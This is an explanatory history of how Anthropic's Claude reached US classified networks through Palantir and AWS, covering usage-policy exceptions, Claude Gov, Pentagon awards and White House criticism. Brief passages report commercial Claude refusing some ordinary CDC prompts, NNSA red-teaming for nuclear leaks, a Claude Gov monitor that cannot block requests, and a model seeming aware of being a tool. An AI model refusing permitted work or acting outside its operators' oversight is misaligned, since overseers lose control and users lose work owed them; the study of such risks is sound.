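# Anthropic's defense and national-security work before the 2026 Pentagon dispute

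## How Claude reached classified government networks, 2023 to November 2024

Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic, an artificial intelligence (AI) company in San Francisco, in 2021. Its main product is Claude, a large language model, which is a program that learns statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and uses them to answer questions, summarize documents and write code. In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, after Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. By then Claude was reportedly the only leading AI model on the Defense Department's classified systems, according to Anthropic's lawsuit challenging the order, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

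Anthropic released the first Claude in March 2023 and says it began laying the groundwork for government work that year. It joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a federal research group, and signed partnerships with cloud providers. It also began spending on approval under FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services. Claude reached classified networks through other companies before Anthropic signed its first direct agreement with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon office that buys AI systems, in 2025.

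### How a commercial model gets onto a classified network

Ordinary users reach Claude over the internet. A classified network has no connection to the internet, so a copy of the model has to run inside it, on government-approved computers. A cloud company usually owns those computers and needs an accreditation for them. A software contractor may run its own separately accredited environment on top and supply the program that analysts use. The model's developer can provide the model through these companies.

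Accreditation is stricter for more sensitive data. The Defense Department grades cloud services by Impact Level (IL). IL4 and IL5 cover controlled unclassified information, which is not classified but is still restricted by law or policy; IL5 is for the more sensitive part of it. IL6 covers classified data up to Secret, the grade for information whose disclosure could seriously damage national security. Top Secret, the next grade up, is for information whose disclosure could do exceptionally grave damage. The IL scale does not cover Top Secret data, which is kept on separate clouds, so a service approved for IL6 cannot take it.

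Intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude through the contractor Palantir, whose environment held an IL6 accreditation, seven months before Claude was authorized at lower levels. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Claude received authorization for IL4, IL5 and FedRAMP "High" (the strictest FedRAMP level) in June 2025. A company also needs a facility clearance, which covers the firm rather than its software, before it can support classified projects itself. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

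The other important company was Amazon, which formed a cloud partnership with the intelligence agencies in 2013 and over the following years built secure computing centers for secret and top secret data. In 2023 and 2024 it invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) cites one anonymous person familiar with the relationship, who said it eased Anthropic's way into the military's closed systems. Amazon declined to comment. The claim is consistent with the public facts, since everything Anthropic offered the government in 2024 ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

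### The June 2024 exceptions

In June 2024 Anthropic announced that government users could get Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet from AWS. AWS offered the models through GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud set aside for US government work, and through the AWS Marketplace for the US Intelligence Community, a catalog from which intelligence agencies obtain software. Most of the uses Anthropic suggested were mundane: citizen services, document review, policy analysis, and training scenarios.

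The larger change was in the contracts. Anthropic had written what it called contractual exceptions to its Usage Policy, the published rules on what customers may and may not do with Claude, for "carefully selected government agencies". (Its later contracts put such terms in a government addendum.) The exceptions permitted foreign intelligence analysis where the law authorized it, and Anthropic gave three examples:

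- combating human trafficking
- identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns
- warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomats to prevent it

All other restrictions stayed, including those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. A separate Anthropic support page also listed domestic surveillance among the restricted uses. According to that page, one factor Anthropic would weigh in tailoring terms for an agency was the agency's willingness to keep up a dialogue with the company.

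Anthropic limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), a level defined in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments that require stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. An ASL-2 model shows early signs of dangerous knowledge, such as about biological weapons, but gives little practical help beyond what a search engine would. A model reaches ASL-3 when it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows a low-level ability to act on its own. All of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2 in mid-2024, so the limit excluded none of them, but it meant the exceptions would not automatically extend to more capable successors.

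One sentence in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) allows the company to make such exceptions. Anthropic may agree to separate terms with some government customers, fitting the limits on use to each customer's "public mission and legal authorities". It may do so if it judges that the contract's restrictions and the applicable safeguards are adequate to mitigate the harms the policy addresses. The sentence does not list any bans that must remain, so it would have allowed Anthropic to drop the ban on weapons design that it chose to keep in June 2024.

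The earliest known version with this government clause took effect on June 6, 2024. Anthropic's earlier *Acceptable Use Policy*, in effect from September 15, 2023, has no similar clause, so the company added it at some point in those nine months. *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*, Anthropic's summary of the 2024 revision for customers, lists a clearer structure, new categories of high-risk use and new disclosure duties, but doesn't mention the clause. The clause was still in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* two years later.

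Anthropic had broad usage bans in place before it did any government work, and agencies needed exceptions from them. The 2023 rules prohibited customers from designing or using weapons, from covertly tracking people, and from using Claude for facial recognition, predictive policing or "battlefield management applications", software that helps commanders follow and direct a fight. The 2024 version kept nearly all of these bans. It bans producing, modifying, designing, marketing and distributing weapons but drops the 2023 verb "utilize", even though Anthropic's June announcement still described a ban on the "use" of weapons. Neither version names autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Anthropic and the Pentagon later disagreed about what the terms forbade.

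### Claude inside Palantir's platform

On November 7, 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership with AWS to supply Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies. Palantir sells software that combines an organization's scattered data for analysis, and government and defense agencies had been its main customers. The deal covered the Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 families, which had become available to Palantir's users earlier that month.

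An analyst in this arrangement works in an application built on Palantir's AI Platform (AIP), which connects language models to an agency's own data. AIP passes the analyst's request to Claude, which runs in Amazon SageMaker, an AWS service for operating machine-learning models. The whole system runs in a Palantir environment with IL6 accreditation, supported by AWS. The Defense Information Systems Agency had granted that accreditation to a limited number of companies, including Palantir and AWS. Claude could therefore work on data up to the Secret level without Anthropic holding an IL6 accreditation.

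People at Palantir told the journalist Reed Albergotti that models like Claude usually make up 10% to 20% of a customized application. Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, writes that they often serve to make the software easier to use or to search data for particular purposes.

The agencies were Palantir's customers. Anthropic supplied the model and AWS the computing, and the companies announced no contract between Anthropic and any agency. They did not mention prices, the Usage Policy or its exceptions. Soon afterwards, an Anthropic employee wrote online that they had checked inside the company and could confirm that the June terms still applied to the Palantir partnership. If so, Anthropic's limits could reach the military only through Palantir, which, Albergotti reports, makes a principle of not trying to control what the US government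 does with its technology.

The companies named general tasks: processing large amounts of complex data quickly, finding patterns and trends, reviewing and preparing documents, and helping officials make better-informed decisions in time-sensitive situations "while preserving their decision-making authorities". Kate Earle Jensen, Anthropic's head of sales and partnerships, stressed intelligence analysis. As evidence that the combination worked, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, cited an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents built on AIP and Claude to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. That example bears only loosely on military intelligence, where sources may be deceptive and a wrong answer can be much harder to detect.

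The practical attraction of partnering with Palantir and Amazon was faster access to classified government networks. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* explained at the time that companies that have already mastered the government's contracting and accreditation requirements have an advantage. Anthropic gained that advantage through its two partners.

### The nuclear weapons evaluation

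Meanwhile, a separate project had taken Claude to a higher classification level for testing. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the US nuclear stockpile, began "red-teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet, deliberately attacking the model to find its weaknesses. NNSA's specialists tried to learn whether someone could get it to help with a nuclear weapon.

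A private company can hardly test alone whether an AI model will share sensitive nuclear information, because much of what would make an answer dangerous is classified. Anthropic's own staff could not reliably tell a harmless answer from a harmful one. Anthropic used its AWS partnership to prepare the model for the government. The pilot later covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to end in February 2025. Anthropic made the work public a week after the Palantir deal, in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). It did not disclose the findings, citing their sensitivity, but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations.

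After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written at a classification level that the company's staff could see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into worrying and benign. On several hundred artificial test prompts, it caught 94.8% of the weapons-related ones and flagged none of the innocent ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. In real use, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. These figures describe a filter on Claude's public traffic and don't show how much Claude 3 Sonnet revealed to NNSA's experts in 2024.

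### Whether Anthropic was first

Anthropic has claimed to be first in more than one way. In November 2024 it told Axios it believed the NNSA project was the first use of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in a top secret environment. In February 2026 a spokesman told Albergotti that Anthropic was "the first frontier AI company to put our models on classified networks". Journalists have sometimes broadened the claim. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* describes Claude as "by public accounts" the first large language model operating inside classified systems.

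Microsoft has a rival claim, because its service went live on May 2, 2024, six months before the Palantir announcement. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reported on May 7 that, after 18 months of work, the company had placed a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in a cloud cut off from the internet, on a network open only to the US government. The model was static, meaning it could read files but not learn from them, so that secrets in one user's question could not surface in another's answer. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, told Manson that it was live and answering questions, and that about 10,000 people could in theory reach it.

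But the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it. That had not changed two weeks later, when *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) surveyed the field. In August, Microsoft and Palantir agreed to offer GPT-4 and other models through AIP, in a deal much like the one Anthropic would sign in November. The deal covered Microsoft's Secret (IL6) and Top Secret clouds, according to *Palantir and Microsoft Partner on AI for National Security* (insideHPC, 2024). The agencies still had to take up the offer (Fortune, 2024).

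The military also had its own chatbot on a secret network. In October 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, described CentGPT, which her team had built. The Washington Times (2024) reported that CentGPT used code from NIPRGPT, the Pentagon's chatbot for unclassified work.

So Claude was almost certainly not the first large language model on a classified network. The spokesman's narrower claim, about AI companies, is better supported. Microsoft, not OpenAI, put GPT-4 in the isolated cloud. The 2024 reports describe that service as awaiting approval and later as on offer, whereas the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that agencies had been using Claude since November 2024. But "put our models on" is generous to Anthropic, which relied on Palantir and Amazon much as OpenAI relied on Microsoft.

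The Top Secret claim depends on when Claude first ran in a top secret environment, and Anthropic has not given that date. The NNSA project began in April 2024, a few weeks before Microsoft's model went live, but Claude may have first run in such an environment later. In its 2026 complaint, Anthropic made a narrower claim than it had made to Axios, saying it was the first frontier lab to work with the Energy Department on evaluating a model in a top secret environment.

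Other developers were also moving into defense work. OpenAI had rewritten its rules to allow some work with the Defense Department. In November 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to defense users, and the contractor Scale AI offered a version called Defense Llama.

### Objections to the Palantir deal

The partnership drew criticism within days, much of it about the contrast between Anthropic's cautious reputation and its new customers. Futurism wrote that the company's terms "conveniently carve out" exceptions for military and intelligence use. People concerned with AI safety raised more detailed objections online.

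One critic objected that militaries already used AI to generate and analyze targets faster than people could, with little apparent oversight. The critic conceded that Claude would probably handle mostly routine requests, but argued that Anthropic could not guarantee this, especially on Amazon hardware it did not control and could not inspect. In the critic's view, Anthropic had quietly narrowed its definition of safety from preventing AI from doing harm to preventing it from doing *unintended* harm.

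The Anthropic employee who confirmed that the June exceptions still applied had offered this as reassurance, since the bans on weapons and domestic surveillance remained. Another critic replied that Anthropic had introduced foreign intelligence analysis with the words "for example", which left room for exceptions it had not announced. A promise to publish every exception would have addressed this objection. The critic also doubted that many employees had seen the contracts, so even a sincere assurance from inside the company might rest on secondhand knowledge.

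The critic also doubted that a software company's terms would restrain US agencies better than existing rules had, since the company cannot see what the agencies do on the network. US law restricted domestic spying before 2013, but the documents that Edward Snowden leaked that year showed intelligence agencies going beyond those limits. US agencies also ran disinformation campaigns on Facebook, although Facebook bans them. The critic wanted a few Anthropic employees to have the access needed to check that the agencies complied.

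Anthropic argued that democracies should have the technology and that careful suppliers should provide it. In its June announcement, it said that AI, used responsibly, could help elected governments serve their people and "promote peace and security", and it gave the example of early warning that leaves time for diplomacy. Jensen described the November deal as bringing "responsible AI solutions" to classified settings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said the company would support national defense except in ways that would make the United States more like its autocratic adversaries.

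These reasons address the objection that Anthropic should not work with the military at all, but not the stronger objection about enforcement. Anthropic monitors ordinary customers' compliance with its Usage Policy and can suspend accounts that break the rules. It announced no equivalent for Palantir's classified environment. In its 2026 complaint, Anthropic needed to show that it posed no threat to military operations, and it wrote that the policy gave it no special capability to "control, oversee, or second-guess" the government's actions.

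## Claude Gov and the Pentagon's $200 million agreements, March to August 2025

In March 2025 the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a set of Claude models that Anthropic built for national-security customers. Anthropic's partners supplied the models, as they had the earlier ones. Anthropic made them public in early June in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). Only people who work in classified environments could use them. That summer Anthropic also gained approval for sensitive unclassified work and signed its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's AI office.

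### How Claude Gov differs from public Claude

Anthropic trains public Claude to refuse some requests, and an intelligence analyst's ordinary work can resemble those requests. Claude Gov refuses less often when it handles classified material. Anthropic listed three other improvements: better understanding of intelligence and defense documents, greater proficiency in languages and dialects important to national security, and better interpretation of complex cybersecurity data. It based the changes on feedback from government customers. It did not publish measurements of the changes or name the languages.

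In its 2026 complaint, Anthropic said that Claude Gov is also less likely to refuse requests about military operations and threat analysis. It described a version for classified networks as "fine-tuned", meaning that Anthropic had trained an existing model further for particular work. A person familiar with the product said it could run in top secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found that Claude Gov can analyze documents marked "Top Secret".

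An incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025 shows why a government user might want such a model. The CDC was using commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The court saw no evidence that the CDC was dissatisfied with the result.

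Claude Gov's training shaped how it tended to respond to requests, while the contract determined which requests customers were allowed to make. For defense users, the contract included a government addendum that relaxed parts of the Usage Policy but kept bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Claude Gov could therefore carry out a request that broke the contract, or refuse one that the contract allowed.

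Anthropic had few ways to check whether customers followed the contract. Commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that records risk scores for prompts but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot directly see how the Defense Department uses the model and has no technical way to enforce the usage limits. Apart from the refusals trained into Claude Gov, the limits depended on the department complying with them.

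Little is public about Claude Gov's safety testing. Anthropic said the models went through "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models, but did not say which tests it ran or give the results. Results for the public Claude models are not a substitute, because Anthropic changed how readily Claude Gov refuses requests, and refusals affect the results of many safety tests. Anthropic also said in its complaint that it never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

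Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the company was the first frontier AI company to provide custom models for national-security customers. That is true only among companies that customized a frontier model of their own, because Scale AI had offered Defense Llama, its version of Meta's model, four months before the Pentagon began using Claude Gov.

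### Clearance for the company, authorization for the software

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The clearance does not approve Claude for any particular network, and employees still need personal clearances to do classified work. Anthropic's usage limits were already in place when the agency granted the clearance, and the court mentioned this in finding that the Defense Department did not regard the limits as a security risk at the time.

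The June 2025 authorizations covered unclassified work. FedRAMP High applied to federal agencies in general, and IL4 and IL5 applied to the Defense Department. None of them affected the classified work that agencies were already doing with Claude through Palantir.

Amazon obtained the FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 authorizations for its government cloud, FedScoop reported. They covered Meta's Llama models as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock, a service that lets customers build software on AI models. The court dates the authorizations to June, and Anthropic announced them on June 11, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) is dated May 23.

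Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) listed document analysis and AI agents that process controlled unclassified information among the suggested uses. Anthropic said that newer models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4, might follow, so agencies using Bedrock were at first limited to older ones. Google's cloud also offered Claude at FedRAMP High, but its Defense Department authorization was only for IL2, the lowest level.

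### Four awards with the same ceiling

OpenAI received the first of the CDAO awards on June 16, 2025. The next day, a CDAO official said more partnerships with frontier AI companies were coming, according to DefenseScoop. On July 14, the CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI (CDAO, 2025). Each of the four awards was worth up to $200 million.

CDAO wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows". An agentic system takes actions as well as producing text. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* compares a program that plans a vacation with one that can also book it. CDAO did not specify which missions the workflows would support. The award notices cover both "warfighting" and "enterprise" work, where "enterprise" means the office functions common to any large organization.

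All four companies signed prototype other transaction agreements. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* explains that these are legally binding but let the Pentagon fund research and prototypes without following all the rules for traditional contracts. The two sides can therefore negotiate more of the terms, which suits companies that sell mainly to the public and have their own conditions of use.

Anthropic said that under the two-year agreement it would help the Defense Department find where frontier AI could be most useful, and then build prototypes fine-tuned on the department's data. It would work with defense experts to anticipate and counter adversaries' uses of AI. It would also exchange technical findings, performance data and user feedback.

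OpenAI emphasized administrative uses, such as improving how service members and their families get health care, making data on programs and purchases easier to examine, and supporting cyber defense. It also said every use had to comply with its own usage policies, so Anthropic was not the only supplier to attach conditions.

Google's offer focused more on computing infrastructure, including its specialized AI chips and "air-gapped" systems, which are cut off from outside networks (Ticong, 2025, *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*). Musk's company used the occasion to launch a government business, Grok for Government (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*).

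The companies wrote these descriptions partly to advertise themselves. The Pentagon's notices use almost identical wording for all four awards, so the agreements may have differed less than the companies' announcements suggest.

### How much money the Pentagon committed

A ceiling is the most that the Pentagon may spend under an agreement. The Pentagon initially obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998 to Anthropic, about 1% of the ceiling, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025). The Defense Department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

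Google's award also came with just under $2 million, as did one to AIQ Phase LLC. xAI almost certainly signed through that company, since CDAO named xAI as the third winner that day. OpenAI had started with just under $2 million too, Breaking Defense (2025) reported in June. The four commitments came to just under $8 million, against a combined ceiling of $800 million. CDAO would reach that ceiling only if it exercised every option in all four agreements, which Breaking Defense noted was not guaranteed.

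In mid-August 2025, recorded spending on Anthropic's agreement was still $2.0 million, according to *HQ08832590014*, the agreement's entry in HigherGov's database of federal contracts. The entry gives an end date of July 14, 2027, which fits Anthropic's description of a two-year agreement, although the Pentagon's notice had estimated completion by July 2026.

HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, the record for OpenAI's agreement, still showed about $2.0 million obligated on March 31, 2026, more than nine months after the award. By then the Pentagon had extended the agreement's end date by a year and raised its maximum recorded value by one dollar. Headlines about $200 million contracts therefore overstated what the companies had been promised. Even the full amount would have been modest for OpenAI, which reported $10 billion in annualized revenue in June 2025.

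### Criticism of the awards

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected to the lack of independent testing. Khlaaf accepted that some experimental projects may not need formal tests or risk assessments, but CDAO meant these systems for "critical national security challenges". Khlaaf argued in the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DoD forges ahead* that military systems have always required an independent check of their makers' claims, and that commercial popularity is no substitute for one. The argument also applies to Claude Gov, for which the public has only Anthropic's assurance.

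Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, focused on xAI. She wrote to the Pentagon about Grok's misinformation and antisemitic posts, xAI's access to sensitive government data, and the possibility that Musk had benefited improperly from his time in government (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract*, 2025).

### What the July agreement added

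Palantir and AWS had brought Claude into the military's classified systems before the July agreement. Anthropic said in its July announcement that Claude was already part of work on classified networks.

The agreement was for new work. According to Anthropic's complaint, the company agreed to help the department identify and develop uses for AI, and later to design a prototype service for it. Anthropic then began scoping possible uses, and says the department told it that Claude was the best solution for some of the proposals.

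CDAO drew a similar distinction when it announced the awards, noting that it was also giving military staff access to commercial models by other routes, including an Army platform and the Maven Smart System, one of the department's data and AI platforms. The $2 million committed to Anthropic in July therefore does not measure the military's total spending on Claude, because agencies were also using it through partners. The usage limits for that work were in terms the partners had accepted, and they applied before the July agreement.

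### Livermore and the $1 offer

Two other deals that summer gave many more government employees access to Claude, though not to Claude Gov. The first was with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an Energy Department lab in California whose work includes nuclear weapons. On July 9, 2025, Anthropic announced that the lab would make Claude for Enterprise available to its entire staff of about 10,000. Claude for Enterprise is the version of the chatbot that Anthropic sells to large organizations, with added controls such as audit logs and role-based access.

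The laboratory had already run a pilot, and about 3,200 of its scientists and operational staff had seen Claude in use at an event in March. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* lists uses that include analyzing data after a nuclear, chemical or biological release, fusion research, and improving code for the laboratory's supercomputers. Anthropic also expected the expansion to help research on nuclear deterrence. The figure of 10,000 is the number of people with access, and Anthropic did not say how many used Claude regularly.

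The second deal was with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government. On August 12, GSA (2025) announced that each participating agency could have Claude for up to a year for $1, with technical help from Anthropic. The offer covered all three branches of government, whereas a $1 offer from OpenAI a week earlier had covered only the executive branch, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Offers Claude to US Government Workers for $1*. Washington Technology's *GSA and Anthropic ink deal for Claude AI across all government branches* (2025) noted that the contract would expire after one year. Anthropic was giving up revenue, presumably hoping that agencies would later pay for a tool their staff had come to rely on.

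The court's orders describe GSA's $1 agreement as one to deliver "Claude Gov", but GSA named two other products, Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government. Claude for Government is an application for sensitive unclassified work. It is authorized at FedRAMP High and runs Anthropic's latest commercial models. Anthropic's *Responsible AI that meets government needs* lists it separately from the Claude Gov models, which are for classified environments. A congressional aide who used Claude under the $1 offer would therefore have been using a commercial model in a more secure setting. GSA terminated the agreement in early 2026, before its first year was over, after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude.

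## The Trump administration's criticism of Anthropic, January to December 2025

While the Defense Department was buying more from Anthropic, White House officials criticized the company for its lobbying on state AI laws and chip exports, its hiring of former Biden officials, and what they saw as its left-wing politics. The most prominent critic was David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's "AI and crypto czar", an informal title for the adviser leading policy in both fields. According to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*, Sacks was a special government employee, a status for temporary or part-time advisers. He also co-hosted *All-In*, a podcast about technology and business.

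### Stargate and Davos

On January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump announced Stargate, a venture in which OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others planned to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure over four years. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says OpenAI’s ‘Stargate’ Venture Seems ‘Chaotic’* (2025) reported that Amodei, who was at the World Economic Forum in Davos, called the project "a bit chaotic" and said it was unclear how much money the partners had committed. Elon Musk, then a Trump ally, said the partners "don't actually have the money."

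Amodei was otherwise fairly friendly to the new administration. He praised its plans to build more energy capacity and supported faster permitting. Trump had just revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required companies to share safety test results with the government. Amodei told Bloomberg that the order had been good but losing it was "not a big deal". He also hoped Trump would keep Biden's limits on chip exports to China.

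The Wall Street Journal's profile of Amodei, *A Tech CEO's Lonely Fight Against Trump* (2025), reported that Sacks saw Amodei's decision to attend Davos instead of the inauguration as one sign that Anthropic would not support Trump's agenda. Other signs, reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* (Crouse, 2025), were that Amodei had called Trump a "feudal warlord" before the 2024 election and had publicly supported Kamala Harris.

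### The proposed ban on state AI laws

Anthropic's first major policy fight with the administration was over the One Big Beautiful Bill, the tax and spending package that Congress debated in the first half of 2025. One provision would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The White House argued that 50 different sets of rules would cause chaos and slow innovation. On May 30, Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* that Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress to vote against the provision.

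Amodei called the proposed ban on state AI laws "too blunt" in a June op-ed. Anthropic preferred a single federal standard to differing state laws, but the ban would have blocked the state laws without replacing them with federal rules. OpenAI and Google supported the ban, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill, and Congress passed the bill without it. Albergotti had predicted that the ban would be hard to pass whatever Anthropic did.

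Anthropic then endorsed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed at the end of September. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. After it passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

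### Chip exports and the Gulf deals

Training and running advanced AI requires large numbers of specialized chips, and American companies design the best ones. The Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule" restricted sales of these chips to the Gulf states. In May 2025 the Trump administration reversed that policy and agreed to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import hundreds of thousands of the chips. Officials reasoned that the sales would draw both countries closer to the United States and crowd China out of the region.

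A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that Ben Buchanan, an architect of the diffusion rule who was then advising Anthropic, opposed the Gulf deal. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, was more guarded in public. He saw the appeal of an American-led AI industry abroad, but compared the new data centers to factories "that can turn out both cars and tanks" and said the centers' security would need close attention.

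Anthropic was firmer about China. In September Amodei told Axios that chips might be the "only advantage we have" over it (*Chips may be "only advantage we have" over China, Amodei says*, 2025). On December 2 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified to a Senate subcommittee that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and were produced in far larger numbers (Chhabra, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). He praised the administration for withholding Nvidia's Blackwell chips, its newest generation, from China and urged it to withhold the slightly weaker H200 too.

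Trump soon allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% cut for the government. In January 2026 Amodei called this a "major mistake", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026).

Anthropic had a commercial interest in chip controls as well as a security argument for them, because they hold back its Chinese competitors. But it also gave up revenue in September 2025, when it stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were based.

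### The Biden-era hires

At a White House meeting in spring 2025, officials complained that Anthropic had hired Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, Albergotti reported. Chhabra had coordinated technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, and Kelly had directed the federal AI Safety Institute. Anthropic had also appointed Buchanan, who had been Biden's adviser on AI. According to the Journal's sources, Sacks took the three appointments as evidence that Anthropic would not go along with his agenda.

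Anthropic also employed people who had worked for Republicans, including the legislative analyst Benjamin Merkel and the lobbyist Mary Croghan. At the December hearing, Chhabra said the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to protect America's lead in AI, and he credited Trump's first administration with starting the controls on chipmaking equipment.

### The "woke AI" order

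On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directed agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, but allowed exceptions for national-security systems. The order did not name Anthropic, but the Journal reported in September that officials close to Sacks had examined whether Claude was "woke AI". Amodei told the paper that Anthropic's aims had nothing to do with "woke" politics or opposition to them.

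The order did not stop the government from buying Claude. GSA announced its $1 offer three weeks later.

### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

The quarrel became much more public in October. On October 13 Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), an essay he had first given as a talk at a conference in Berkeley, California. He compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds only a pile of clothes. With AI, Clark wrote, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He also said some people were spending huge sums to persuade the public otherwise.

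Clark said he was "deeply afraid" because Anthropic's newest model sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool, and because AI systems were beginning to write parts of the code used to build their successors. His policy proposals were milder than his language. He wanted the public to force AI companies to share economic data, monitor their products for harm to children and mental health, and publish details about systems that pursue the wrong goals. He did not mention SB 53 or propose that the government license AI models.

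Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He added that it was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

A Bloomberg column, Lee's *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025), prompted Sacks to post a denial that he was targeting the company. He pointed out that the White House had recently approved the Claude app for government use. He said Anthropic had chosen to present itself "as a foe of the Trump administration", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025). He later wrote that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states". 404 Media's *Anthropic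 Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* interpreted this post as a reference to SB 53. The law's requirements to publish safety protocols and protect whistleblowers do not concern a model's political views.

### How well the charge holds up

Regulatory capture happens when a company shapes regulation for its own advantage, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. According to Sacks, Anthropic's warnings frighten the public and lawmakers, who respond with strict rules. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can afford the lawyers and testing that the rules require, but a startup often can't, so the rules protect the large company from new rivals.

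Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused AI safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country", according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Most leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California, so the state's laws reach nearly all of them.

Critics also cited the Biden-era hires. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group, linked the hires to the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that under Biden's policy, AI startups were "not going to be allowed to exist". His claim is not evidence of what Anthropic hired these people to do.

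The text of SB 53 weakens the charge. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, so its duties applied to Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $7 billion a year, but not to startups. A startup that grew past the threshold would face the same duties, but by then it could presumably afford to publish a safety protocol. Amodei (2025) writes in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic supported the exemption and proposed an early version of it.

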